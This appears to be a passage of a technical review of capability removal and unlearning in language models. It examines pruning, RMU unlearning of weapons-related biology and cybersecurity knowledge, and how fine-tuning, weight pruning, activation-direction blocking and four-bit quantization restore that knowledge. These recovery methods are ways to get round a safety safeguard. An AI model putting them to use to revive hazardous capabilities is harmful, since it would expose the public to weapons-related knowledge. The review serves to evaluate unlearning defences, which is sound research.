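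The scoring may partly explain this. Michaud and colleagues used a shortcut to estimate the effect of deleting each part. The estimates matched the true effects fairly well for neurons (a correlation of 0.80 on a logarithmic scale) but hardly at all for the channels (0.05). Pochinkov and Schoots's score is also indirect, since it measures how active a neuron is on code, not whether the model needs it to write code.

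### Suppressing a capability without deleting neurons

If a capability is spread over many neurons, a developer can try to change how they work together instead of deleting them. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, do this with low-rank adapters, the kind of small added matrices that Dhoka and colleagues used for healing. To each original weight matrix W, they add the product of two narrow matrices, A and B:

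W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

The constant α sets the size of the change, and r is its *rank*, the number of independent directions in which it can act. Fu and colleagues mostly used a rank of 2, which is tiny for matrices with thousands of rows. They trained A and B on questions that each had one right and one wrong answer, so as to reduce

L = log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer)

Extra penalties kept the added matrices small and limited their effect on general text.

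Llama-3.2-1B preferred the right answer 20 to 43 percentage points less often on five tasks, including translation and moral reasoning. Its perplexity on general text stayed close to 11.1, and its average score on a broad set of tasks fell from 0.50 to no lower than 0.47. Older methods, which find important components and add noise to them, were less precise. One reduced accuracy by 38 points on a task that involves identifying who receives an object in a sentence, but raised perplexity to 104.

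Some results look more like a reversed preference than a lost capability. A model that could not tell a right answer from a wrong one would prefer the right one about half the time. In a wider trial, the model's score fell from 94.4% to 19.4% on moral reasoning and from 100% to 0% on mathematical computation. Unless most of these comparisons were exact ties, the model consistently preferred the wrong answer, so it could still tell the two apart. The loss L allows this because it keeps falling after the two answers become equally likely. Fu and colleagues also show individual questions on which the preference flipped.

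The SCALPEL paper does not test whether fine-tuning brings the capabilities back, and it presents the method mainly as a tool for studying how models store capabilities. SCALPEL leaves the original weights unchanged, so removing the matrices it adds restores the original model exactly. A developer could merge the added matrices into the weights before release, but the merged model would still differ from the original in only two directions per weight matrix.

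### Relearning a pruned concept

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested whether models regain a concept after pruning. They fine-tuned small language models to mark the names of people, places and organizations in news text, then tried to delete the concept of a place name. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, deleted the top half, and retrained the model on the same task.

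The researchers scored the models by F1, which combines the share of names the model marked that were correct with the share of all names it found. A perfect model scores 1. Pruning lowered the score of DistilBERT, which has 66 million weights, from 0.937 to 0.034. Two passes through the training data raised it to 0.915, recovering 98% of the loss, and after eight passes it had reached 0.928.

This shows that the model could relearn the task after the neurons were deleted, but it doesn't show that the concept survived in the remaining weights. The original fine-tuning took only three passes, so relearning the task was not much faster than learning it the first time. A better test would have given the same training to a half-pruned model that had never learned the task.

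Such a comparison exists for small chess models, but they lost the skill through unlearning or because researchers withdrew its training examples, not through pruning. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the same level as models that had once had it. A gap of that size for DistilBERT would have been strong evidence that it still held the concept.

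The results for DistilGPT2, another small model, cast doubt on the ranking. Deleting the half of its neurons that ranked highest for place names lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas deleting a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. At least in this model, the neurons that responded most distinctively to place names were not the ones that contributed most to its F1 score.

After retraining, the concept reappeared in different layers. In the original DistilBERT, the last layer had the largest share of the neurons that responded most distinctively to place names, about 22% after adjusting for layer size. In the retrained model, the last layer's share was 9%, and layer 4, two layers earlier, had the largest share, at 20%. In the retrained GPT-2, the concept was spread fairly evenly across the layers.

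The neurons that took over had often responded to related words before. One neuron in DistilBERT originally responded most to a mix of words including "Egyptian" and "Bronze". After two passes of retraining, it responded most to words including "Damascus" and "Maltese", and after eight passes "Bronze" was back among them. Lo and colleagues caution that the link between a neuron's old and new roles is only a tendency.

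### Why relearning is easy

Large networks have spare capacity. Siam and colleagues could delete 15–20% of the neurons in their specialized models before accuracy fell steeply, so the remaining neurons in a pruned network can probably perform additional functions.

A network's representations of different concepts also overlap. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a concept is usually a pattern across many neurons. If 1,000 neurons contribute equally to a signal meaning "this is a place name", deleting 500 of them halves the signal's strength without changing its meaning, and the next layer can compensate by doubling its response. In real networks the contributions are unequal, so deleting the neurons that contribute most does more damage, but many that contribute a little can remain. Fine-tuning then favors the neurons that need the least adjustment, such as those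 that already respond to nationalities.

Overlap could also explain what happened when Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models on harmful examples. The models largely went back to giving harmful answers, although some only looked like harmful content and contained nothing usable. The researchers concluded that pruning had disrupted the models' ability to write harmful answers without erasing the knowledge behind them.

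The deleted weights may also be recoverable. In *Roots Beneath the Cut*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that the pattern of deleted weights in image generators can reveal what was deleted.

### Narrow models

A developer could also prune a general model until it is good at only one useful thing. Michaud and colleagues suggest that such a model might be safer because it would have fewer dangerous capabilities. However, they did not check what their pruned Llama model could still do besides predict Python code, or whether fine-tuning could restore its other skills.

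Pruning for one use can leave nearby abilities intact. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) describes pruning a model made up of many *experts*, sub-networks of which only a few process each token. The researchers used four languages to decide which experts to keep for translation. The pruned model also remained good at translating Russian, Mandarin and Spanish, which were not among those four, so the data used for pruning does not show everything the model can still do.

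Developers can also narrow a model by training alone, and two papers suggest that the lost abilities are easy to restore. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) studied Goedel-Prover-V2, a model whose specialization in formal mathematics had reduced its accuracy at using software tools from 89.4% to nearly zero. Fine-tuning on 100 examples of tool use within formal mathematics improved its tool use in general, which suggests that the broader skill had survived. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) trained a model to forget everything outside a chosen domain, but after fine-tuning on 400 general instructions, about 40% of attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded.

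Michaud and colleagues did remove a skill in a much simpler setting. They trained small networks, each on two families of puzzles about strings of ones and zeros, in which the network had to say whether the number of ones in certain positions was odd or even. They then deleted as many neurons as they could without permanently losing the network's ability to solve the first family, and checked whether a little more training would bring back the second. It often did, at least in part. This training was too short for a network to learn such a puzzle from nothing, so the recovered skill must have come partly from what pruning had left behind. In some networks, though, the second skill did not come back. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights could give opposite results.

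Training the networks differently before pruning made removal reliable. Michaud and colleagues trained them for another 10,000 steps on the first family alone, with a penalty called *group lasso* added to the loss:

total loss = L_first + λ · (sum over neurons of ‖w_n‖)

Here w_n is the list of weights going into and out of neuron n, ‖w_n‖ is its length, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the lengths are not squared, the pressure on a neuron stays constant as its weights shrink, so the penalty can push the weights of unneeded neurons all the way to zero. With squared lengths, the pressure would fade as the weights shrank. The network could no longer use those neurons for the second family of puzzles, and the researchers could not recover its ability to solve them at any level of pruning.

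The same penalty made Llama-3.2-1B easier to prune but slightly worse at predicting Python. Pruning the model first and repairing it afterwards took less training, so Michaud and colleagues used that method for their main comparisons. They did not test whether the penalty had removed any of Llama's other skills.

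## Unlearning weapons-related knowledge with RMU

A developer can retrain parts of a network, rather than delete them, so that the model handles one subject badly. The best-known way to do this for weapons-related knowledge is RMU (*Representation Misdirection for Unlearning*), which Li and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark. Researchers still compare newer methods with it, for example in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

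### How RMU works

RMU targets the activations partway through a network, whereas most unlearning methods adjust a model according to its outputs. Later layers receive only what earlier layers pass on, so if the targeted activations become large and meaningless whenever the text is hazardous, the rest of the model can't produce a sensible answer.

Li and colleagues start with two copies of the model and keep one of them frozen. They choose a layer and draw a random direction u, a list of numbers with an overall length of 1, which stays the same for the whole run. The other copy then reads hazardous text, and the first part of the loss measures how far its activations at the chosen layer are from an enlarged version of u:

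L_forget = average of ‖M(t) − c · u‖²

Here M(t) is the list of activations for token t, and c sets the target's size. The loss reaches zero only if every token of hazardous text produces the same activations, c · u.

The second part of the loss holds the model in place on harmless text, by comparing its activations with those of the frozen copy:

L_retain = average of ‖M(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

Training minimizes L_forget + α · L_retain. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200. They measured the loss at layer 7 and changed only the feed-forward weights in layers 5, 6 and 7. The other 29 of the model's 32 layers stayed unchanged.

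An earlier version of RMU pushed the model's activations toward those of a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues found that this worked because it made the activations larger, not because of their direction, so they switched to a random direction. This suggests that RMU disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text rather than finding and erasing particular facts.

The hazardous biology text came from the scientific papers used to write the WMDP questions, and the cybersecurity text came from documents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model never saw the questions. Li and colleagues left chemistry out because they were unsure that the safety benefit would justify the damage to general ability. They used Wikipedia articles as the harmless text. They had also collected harmless papers on biology and computing, but RMU worked better with harmless text that had little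 in common with the forget set, since similar text partly retaught what the method was removing.

That choice made the method less precise. The treated model kept its scores on college biology and college computer science, but lost much of its score on introductory virology and computer security. In a separate trial, Li and colleagues used RMU to remove knowledge of international and professional law. They had meant to keep the model's knowledge of jurisprudence, but its score on that subject fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Łucki and colleagues describe the treated Zephyr as highly sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous concept appears in the prompt, the model distorts its activations for all the tokens that follow.

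### The developers' results

By the usual tests, RMU was a clear advance. It lowered Zephyr's biology score to 31.2% and its cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%. On Yi-34B, a larger model, the biology score fell from 75.3% to 30.7%, while the MMLU score fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. Of the three older methods that Li and colleagues also tried on Zephyr, SCRUB lowered the biology score most, but only to 43.8%, and it cut the MMLU score from 58.1% to 51.2%.

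To look for leftover knowledge, Li and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the model's inner layers. The classifiers did little better than guessing, which they took as evidence that RMU does more than mask knowledge. They also applied RMU to Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr was made, and fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set until the loss stopped falling. Its cybersecurity score recovered, and they concluded that RMU "does not mitigate risks from open-source models". But this experiment can't show whether RMU had hidden the knowledge or removed it, because training on the forget set would teach the subject even to a model that had never known it.

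### Recovery after five or ten examples

Łucki and colleagues addressed this problem by fine-tuning on very little text, or on text that did not cover the hazardous material. They compared the version of Zephyr-7B released by RMU's developers with two versions they trained themselves, one using an unlearning method called NPO and the other trained to refuse hazardous questions.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed NPO as a more stable form of *gradient ascent*, which reverses ordinary training to make the forget set less probable. Gradient ascent keeps changing the model at full strength even after it has forgotten the text, and the model soon writes gibberish about everything. NPO instead minimizes (2/β) · log(1 + (p / p_original)^β), averaged over the forget set, where p is the probability the model now gives an answer, p_original is the probability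 it gave before unlearning, and β controls how fast the updates weaken as p falls. With β = 1, once an answer has become 100 times less probable, NPO pushes it down with about 2% of the initial strength. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly with NPO than with gradient ascent. Łucki and colleagues still found that plain NPO ruined Zephyr's general ability, so they added a retain loss.

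Before any treatment, Zephyr scored 64.4% on the biology questions in these tests. The table shows how the three treated versions scored before and after each attempt to recover the knowledge.

| Biology score (%) | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| After fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
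| After deleting selected weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

RMU was the easiest of the three methods to reverse. Five forget-set examples restored 94% of the points it had removed, compared with 81% for refusal training and 51% for NPO. On cybersecurity, five examples raised the RMU model's score from 27.7% to 41.7%, almost the original 42.6%, although the original score was low.

The retain-set results matter most for deciding whether the knowledge survived, since fine-tuning on hazardous papers can also teach new facts. Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some recovery tests put substantial new information into the model. The biology retain set contained papers on general biology and, by definition, did not overlap with the forget set. Fine-tuning on ten examples from it, at most about 10,000 tokens, enabled the RMU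 model to answer roughly 400 more of the 1,273 questions correctly. Ten passages of general biology can't contain the answers to 400 questions about weapons-related biology, so the model must already have had most of those answers.

General biology is still somewhat related to the test. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a replication on Llama-3-8B, used the school mathematics problems of GSM8K instead. Fine-tuning on these raised an RMU model's biology score from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%. Its MMLU score fell slightly, from 62.5% to 59.2%, so the gain did not come from a general improvement. The MMLU check is needed because the biology score can also rise as part of a general improvement. Another unlearning method had reduced the model's MMLU score to 24.9%, no better than guessing, and the same fine-tuning raised both that score and the biology score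 by almost 30 points. In that case, the unlearning may simply have broken the model and the fine-tuning repaired it.

None of these experiments gave the same fine-tuning to a reference model that had never read the hazardous text, so their results aren't recovery fractions in the strict sense. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) reports this comparison for image models. Fine-tuning on retained data restored accuracy on the forgotten data in most unlearned models, but not in a model retrained without that data.

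The evidence on NPO is less clear. Łucki and colleagues found that it resisted recovery better than RMU or refusal training and wrote that it "shows signs of deep unlearning". It also damaged general ability more, lowering the MMLU score to 52.1%, compared with 57.1% for RMU. Some of its apparent recovery may be test-taking skill rather than biology knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues showed that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on these questions, and the NPO model reached 47.4% after five forget-set examples. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the NPO and refusal versions on multiple-choice questions, which could have revived such a skill, but fine-tuned the RMU version on plain text. With 1,000 retain-set examples, however, all three versions recovered fully.

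### Undoing unlearning by pruning

Fine-tuning always leaves some doubt about what the model learned from the new text, but pruning leaves much less, because setting weights to zero involves no training. Łucki and colleagues used *set difference pruning*, which *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes as finding the neurons that contribute only to the unlearning. The technique scores each weight's importance on hazardous text and its importance to general ability, then deletes the weights that rank high on the first score but not on the second.

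Pochinkov and Schoots made a similar comparison between two kinds of text to delete a capability. Here, deleting the selected weights restored a capability because those weights served a different function. In a model treated with RMU, the weights that strongly affect hazardous text but little else probably include those that produce the large, meaningless activations.

Deleting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights raised its score from 29.9% to 54.0%, or about 300 more correct answers, and lowered its MMLU score only from 57.1% to 56.5%. The remaining weights must have already contained the facts behind those answers. RMU had blocked the model from using them, and the deletion restored access to many of them. The same technique deleted 2.4% of the refusing model's weights and 2.0% of the NPO model's. The NPO model reached only 40.4%, less than a model could score by always choosing the longest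 answer, so this result is little evidence that its knowledge had survived.

Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, compared the activations of the original Zephyr and the RMU-treated version on hazardous prompts. In the treated model, the activations became much larger immediately after the layer that RMU targets. They estimated the direction of this added signal and blocked it throughout the network. The treated model then mostly stopped writing gibberish and regained about 71% of the points it had lost in biology and 45% of those in cybersecurity.

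They attributed the rest of the loss to a deeper form of unlearning. RMU had changed what certain neurons pass on when they respond to hazardous text, so those neurons might no longer contribute usefully. Their preliminary checks were inconclusive. Łucki and colleagues later repeated the experiment but let the direction of the added signal differ from layer to layer. The biology score then rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's, which leaves no loss on this test for deeper unlearning to explain. They found these directions using the original model, and without it the score reached only 52.5–54.6%.

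On Llama-3-8B, blocking the added signal raised the RMU model's biology score from 28.0% to 53.9%. Blocking random directions produced no significant gain, so the improvement depends on which directions are blocked.

### Relearning from public text

The recovery of unlearned content after fine-tuning on harmless text is called *benign relearning*. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested it with written answers, which are harder to get right by elimination or by guessing from length. They applied five unlearning methods to Zephyr-7B, including gradient ascent and NPO. They then took 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same topics, and had a language model write paragraphs of general background. They checked that none of the paragraphs directly answered a test question.

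After being fine-tuned on these paragraphs, the models answered 70 WMDP questions without seeing the options, and GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. Gradient ascent lowered this to 1.27, and fine-tuning raised it to 6.20. NPO lowered it to 1.29, and fine-tuning raised it to 4.97. The gradient ascent model ended slightly above the original, possibly because the original tended to avoid answering some questions and fine-tuning weakened that tendency.

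In a control experiment on multiple-choice questions, the effect of fine-tuning depended on the content of the text. The gradient ascent model scored 24.7% before fine-tuning and 25.1% after fine-tuning on gibberish, but 47.8% after fine-tuning on relevant general text. Relevant text in German raised the score almost as much, to 43.8%.

Hu and colleagues also checked whether the new text alone could have taught the answers. They used it to fine-tune models that had not been trained on the target material, and these models did no better on the test than before. This is close to the reference comparison that the other studies lack, but it used invented biographies, lists of names and passages from Harry Potter rather than WMDP.

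Hu and colleagues used the lists of names to help explain why benign relearning works. They trained a model to memorize lists in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark", then used unlearning until the model never produced the pair. When they fine-tuned it on the same lists, cut off after "Anthony", the model began to write "Mark" after "Anthony" again, although "Mark" appeared nowhere in the new text. The pair came back in all 100 trials when it had appeared seven times in the original data, but never when it had appeared only once. Unlearning had made both names improbable but left the association between them, so restoring "Anthony" also restored "Mark".

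Researchers disagree about which texts are most likely to restore unlearned knowledge. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, reports that relearning works better the more the new text overlaps with the forget set. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* argues that this comparison was unfair because models also trained for more steps on the larger sets of text. When the number of steps was equal, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared, and on questions about Harry Potter even Latin filler text worked about as well.

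The form of the sentences mattered more than their subject matter. The researchers made a model forget the names of some invented authors, then fine-tuned it either on other facts about those authors or on questions about the names of different authors. The questions about different authors restored the forgotten names more consistently. A relearning test that uses only one kind of harmless text could therefore miss knowledge that another kind would bring back.

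The weights may also have changed very little. In networks trained to identify logical clauses, *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that erasing a clause often left the weights close to their old values. Fine-tuning on unrelated clauses then moved them back along much the same path. RMU's loss changes activations a lot on hazardous text, but RMU updates so few layers that most of the network has no changes to reverse.

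### Models served behind an interface

Li and colleagues designed RMU for companies that keep their weights private and let customers use a model through an interface. If such a company lets customers fine-tune the model, it can apply RMU afterwards, just before deployment. Customers then cannot prune the treated model, edit its activations or train it further. Li and colleagues state that fine-tuning after unlearning is outside the threat they considered, and that their method does not solve the problem for open-weight models. In a reply published with Arditi and Chughtai's note, one of the WMDP paper's authors repeated this point and wondered whether "circuit breaking" might describe RMU better than "unlearning".

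This is a reasonable defense of RMU as a safeguard, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. The protection depends on the company making the last change to the weights. If a customer fine-tunes the model after RMU, even for a harmless purpose, the hazardous knowledge may return, as it did after a model was fine-tuned on school mathematics. The company would need to reapply RMU and test the result after each customer's fine-tuning. Łucki and colleagues accept that their tests assume more access than RMU was built to withstand, but they argue that such tests are needed to find out whether knowledge has left the weights, and that open-weight models are now powerful enough for this to matter.

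### Multiple-choice scores and useful answers

A recovered WMDP score also doesn't prove that a model has regained the ability to help someone cause harm. Hu and colleagues tested a model that answered 51.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly before RMU and 30.9% after it. Fine-tuning the RMU model on relevant public text raised its accuracy to 48.1%, but the grade for its written answers, which RMU had lowered from 5.92 to 1.89, recovered only to 2.24. Most of these written answers just repeated a single token.

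That failure came largely from the obstruction, not from missing knowledge. When Hu and colleagues cleared the layer that RMU had corrupted and then fine-tuned the model, the grade for its written answers reached 4.84. The multiple-choice score was lower this time, at 40.3%, presumably because clearing the layer also destroyed some useful weights. Either score alone would have been misleading about how much the model could still do.

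The replication on Llama-3-8B also checked whether the model's written explanations supported its answers, through a manual reading of a small sample of answers that changed when RMU's added signal was blocked. When the model switched to the correct option, its explanation supported that choice in only 40% of cases. The figure was 63% for questions the RMU model answered correctly both before and after the signal was blocked, so some of the incoherence was present before the recovery. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* concludes that multiple-choice accuracy overstates how much usable knowledge returns.

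## What four-bit quantization does to an unlearned model

Restoring unlearned knowledge by fine-tuning takes deliberate effort, but developers and users routinely quantize models. Plain rounding uses no text, so any knowledge that reappears afterward must already have been in the unlearned weights. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues found that storing each weight in four bits brought back most of what their models had supposedly forgotten. Experiments on hazardous knowledge have mostly found smaller effects.

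### How rounding works

A simple quantizer takes a group of weights and rounds each one to the nearest multiple of a step size, Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · Round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Here w is a weight, max|w| is the largest absolute value in the group, and N is the number of bits. Suppose the largest value is 200, which is far bigger than in a real model but makes the arithmetic easy. At four bits, Δ is 200 / 8 = 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0, and every weight between 12.5 and 37.5 becomes 25. At eight bits, Δ is 200 / 128, or about 1.56, so rounding moves a weight by at most about 0.78.

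Unlearning usually changes each weight very little, because developers keep the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) low to avoid damaging the model. Zhang and colleagues found rates of 0.00001 or less in three common unlearning benchmarks, compared with 0.0001 to 0.0003 in the ordinary training of several large models. They argue that four-bit quantization therefore rounds most weights to the same values in the unlearned model as in the original.

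A small update can still change a weight's rounded value if the weight starts near a rounding boundary, so the common summary of this argument, "small updates vanish", isn't quite right. In the example above, a weight of exactly 0 has to change by 12.5 before its rounded value changes, but a weight of 12.4 that increases by only 0.2 crosses a boundary and rounds to 25 instead of 0.

For a weight at a random position in its interval, the chance of crossing a boundary is about |change| / Δ, as long as the change is smaller than Δ. If each weight changes by 0.5, that chance is 0.5 / 25 = 2% at four bits and 0.5 / 1.56 = 32% at eight bits. Out of 100 such weights at four bits, about 98 stay the same and two jump by 25. Rounding therefore keeps the average change at 0.5 but replaces many small changes with a few large ones. We can't determine from the arithmetic alone whether those few have the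 same effect on the model's behavior.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, measured how far gradient ascent moved the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, and found a typical change of about 0.0000012. They used NF4, a four-bit format whose 16 values are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. The narrowest gap between values was about 0.0012 for the weights they examined, so roughly one weight in 1,000 would cross a boundary and round to a different value. That is still about eight million of the model's eight billion weights.

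### Forgotten news articles and novels

Zhang and colleagues used models from MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning. Its developers had fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on BBC news articles that appeared after the model's release, and ICLM-7B on the Harry Potter novels and related pages from a fan site. The forget set was some of the news articles for Llama 2 and the novels for ICLM. The developers had also fine-tuned a copy of each model on the retain set alone, which provides a true reference model.

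The researchers tested six unlearning methods: gradient ascent and NPO, each used alone or with one of two retain losses. One retain loss continues ordinary training on the retain set, and the other keeps the model's output probabilities on that set close to the original model's. The researchers measured what the models still knew with two scores based on overlap in wording. One compared a model's continuation of a passage with the real text, and the other compared its answers to questions about the text with the correct answers.

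Models unlearned with a retain loss kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget when tested at full precision, and 83% after four-bit quantization. An audit at full precision would have missed most of the remaining knowledge. The table shows the scores on questions about the forgotten news articles and the recovery fraction for each four-bit model.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | Recovery fraction at 4 bits |
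|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 66.4 | 54.4 | 1 |
| Reference | 33.1 | – | 36.0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 28.9 | 26.9 | 50.1 | 0.77 |
| Gradient ascent + output matching | 27.1 | 29.0 | 50.9 | 0.81 |
| NPO + retain training | 46.1 | 44.2 | 51.4 | 0.84 |
| NPO + output matching | 36.6 | 37.2 | 53.7 | 0.96 |

Quantization lowers the original model's score too, so the recovery fraction has to use only four-bit scores. For gradient ascent with retain training, it is (50.1 − 36.0) / (54.4 − 36.0) = 14.1 / 18.4, or about 0.77. At full precision, the same calculation gives (28.9 − 33.1) / (63.9 − 33.1) = −0.14. The unlearned model had scored lower on knowledge of the articles than a model never trained on them, yet most of that knowledge was still in its weights.

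Rounding to eight bits changed the unlearned models' scores on these questions by no more than two points. This small change is consistent with the size of the rounding steps, which are 16 times smaller at eight bits than at four.

Quantization also had a large effect on recitation. Gradient ascent with output matching lowered the model's score for continuing passages of the Harry Potter novels from 99.8 to 13.0, slightly below the reference model's 14.3. Four-bit quantization raised the score to 75.6, compared with 85.3 for the quantized original and 13.6 for the quantized reference, a recovery fraction of 0.86. One method, gradient ascent with retain training, did better on this test. Its score rose only from 0.0 to 17.9, a recovery fraction of 0.06, although the recovery fraction for the same model's answers to questions about the novels was 0.76.

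Four-bit quantization also largely undid the side effects of unlearning. Gradient ascent with retain training had lowered the model's score on retained news articles from 55.2 to 34.2. Quantization raised it to 47.7, close to the 48.2 that the original model scored after the same quantization.

Without a retain loss, both gradient ascent and NPO reduced every knowledge score to zero, on both forgotten and retained text. The gradient ascent model stayed at zero after quantization because the method had ruined it. The NPO model partly recovered, scoring 25.4 on the forgotten articles and 27.9 on the retained ones. Quantization therefore repaired general damage to the NPO model at least as much as it restored the forgotten knowledge.

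More careful quantization did not help. GPTQ and AWQ, two common methods, use sample text to reduce rounding errors. This text is usually general, such as Wikipedia articles, so it has little to do with the forget set. After gradient ascent with retain training, the four-bit scores on the news questions were 50.4 with GPTQ and 50.7 with AWQ, compared with 50.1 for plain rounding.

The size of the updates can't fully explain these results. MUSE's developers taught the models the articles and novels at a learning rate of 0.00001, the same rate that Zhang and colleagues used for unlearning. If rounding simply erased small updates, it would have erased this knowledge too. But the quantized original still scored 18.4 points above the quantized reference on the news questions, down from 30.8 points at full precision. Knowledge of the articles survived rounding much better than its suppression did,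 perhaps because suppression depends on a more delicate balance among the weights, which rounding upsets.

### Quantized models that never went through unlearning

Quantization alone could also reduce hazardous knowledge by degrading the model. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama-3 8B, using the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with MMLU scores for comparison.

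| Bits per weight | WMDP, GPTQ | WMDP, AWQ | MMLU, GPTQ | MMLU, AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (no quantization) | 58 | 58 | 62 | 62 |
| 8 | 58 | 58 | 62 | 62 |
| 4 | 56 | 57 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 45 | 52 | 46 | 53 |
| 2 | 25 | 24 | 24 | 27 |

After correction for guessing, the four-bit models kept 94–97% of their hazardous knowledge, so an ordinary four-bit model is about as hazardous as the original by this measure. The three-bit models kept 61% with GPTQ and 82% with AWQ, but they kept slightly less of their general knowledge, 57% and 76%. The two-bit models lost both kinds of knowledge. No setting removed the hazardous knowledge and left a useful model.

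### Hazardous knowledge after unlearning

Kolbeinsson and colleagues also quantized a model after applying RMU, which had lowered its WMDP score from 58% to 29%. At four bits, the score was 27% with GPTQ and 29% with AWQ, and at three bits it was 26% and 27%. The four-bit models still scored 53% and 56% on MMLU, so general damage doesn't explain why the hazardous knowledge didn't return.

RMU withstands quantization, but the knowledge may still be in the model. Łucki and colleagues recovered most of it from another RMU model with a little fine-tuning. Quantization can therefore show that knowledge was hidden, but not that it was removed.

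Zhang and colleagues found the opposite when they used RMU on the Harry Potter novels. Four-bit quantization raised the score on questions about the novels from 0.0 to 29.3. However, RMU had also reduced the retain-set score from 66.9 to 0.0, and quantization raised it to 41.8. The full-precision model was broken, so this result is weak evidence about how RMU behaves when it works as intended.

Sadhu and colleagues tested several other unlearning methods on WMDP with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B. Most of the gains after four-bit quantization were small, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the largest. The maximum recovery is 5 percentage points in the abstract and 6 to 7 in the introduction, but the main results include a gain of 13.3 points. An appendix lists a gain of 23.3 points for a model and method that gained only 1.7 in the main results.

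Some of the small gains could be due to chance. Sadhu and colleagues say they tested on 100 questions. With that many, the score of a model that answers about a quarter correctly has a standard deviation of about 4 points. Scores such as 76.3% are impossible with exactly 100 questions, so they may have used more or averaged several runs, but even with 300 questions the standard deviation would be about 2.5 points.

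The 5-point gain reported in the abstract is particularly unconvincing. It comes from a Llama model whose biology score rose from 26.0% to 31.0%, but gradient ascent had already reduced that model's MMLU score from 60.3% to 23.5%. The model had lost nearly all the knowledge that MMLU tests, so the gain may not reflect hazardous knowledge.

A better example is Qwen-3-8B on cybersecurity. One method, which combined a variant of NPO with limits on changes that would affect retained knowledge, lowered its cybersecurity score from 53.7% to 33.3%. Quantization then raised the score to 44.3%, recovering about half of the loss. The model's MMLU score was still 71.5%, close to the original 74.1%, so this looks like real recovery. Four-bit quantization can therefore bring back a substantial part of a model's hazardous knowledge, although it usually brought back much less in these tests.

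### Why the results differ

Quantization had little to restore in some models because unlearning had barely lowered their hazardous-knowledge scores. In tests by Sadhu and colleagues, methods based on NPO or on protecting retained knowledge lowered the scores of the more capable models by only 1.6 points on average. The models that forgot most had often lost their general ability as well.

The source of the knowledge may also matter. MUSE's developers had recently fine-tuned their models on the articles and novels, whereas models learn most of what WMDP tests during pretraining. Zhang and colleagues also tested facts about famous people, which models learn in pretraining too. Gradient ascent lowered the score on questions about these people from 76.4 to 27.6, and four-bit quantization raised it to 49.3, recovering 44% of the loss. NPO lowered it to 36.1, and quantization raised it to only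 42.7, recovering 16%. These percentages are calculated against the unquantized original model's score, so they somewhat understate recovery, but it is clearly smaller than on the news articles.

The unlearning method may matter too. RMU's large distortion of the activations may survive rounding better than a slight shift in the probabilities of particular answers. None of the experiments varied one of these factors while keeping the rest fixed, so their relative importance is unclear.

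Another difference is which weights get rounded. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) trained low-rank adapters, or small added matrices, to make Llama-3-8B forget facts about invented authors. The model's main weights were already stored in four bits. They then simulated four-bit rounding of the adapters alone. Rounding raised accuracy on the forgotten facts from 2.8% to 26.2% after unlearning by gradient ascent, and from 0.8% to 15.1% after a similar method with a retain loss. Accuracy on the retain set barely changed.

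This process differs from the one Zhang and colleagues studied, since the rounding coarsens the adapters and leaves the main weights unchanged. Khan and Sohel did not see the effect when they merged the adapters into the main weights and quantized the combined model to four bits. Developers who use adapters would therefore need to test the exact combination they plan to release.

Khan and Sohel also conclude that eight-bit rounding is harmless, but their evidence is weak. They report exactly zero accuracy at eight bits for every model, including some that had never lost the facts and scored about 60% at both full precision and four bits. The most likely explanation is a fault in the eight-bit test. The eight-bit scores from Zhang and colleagues are more believable because they are close to the full-precision scores for both the original model and the unlearned ones.

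### Unlearning before or after compression

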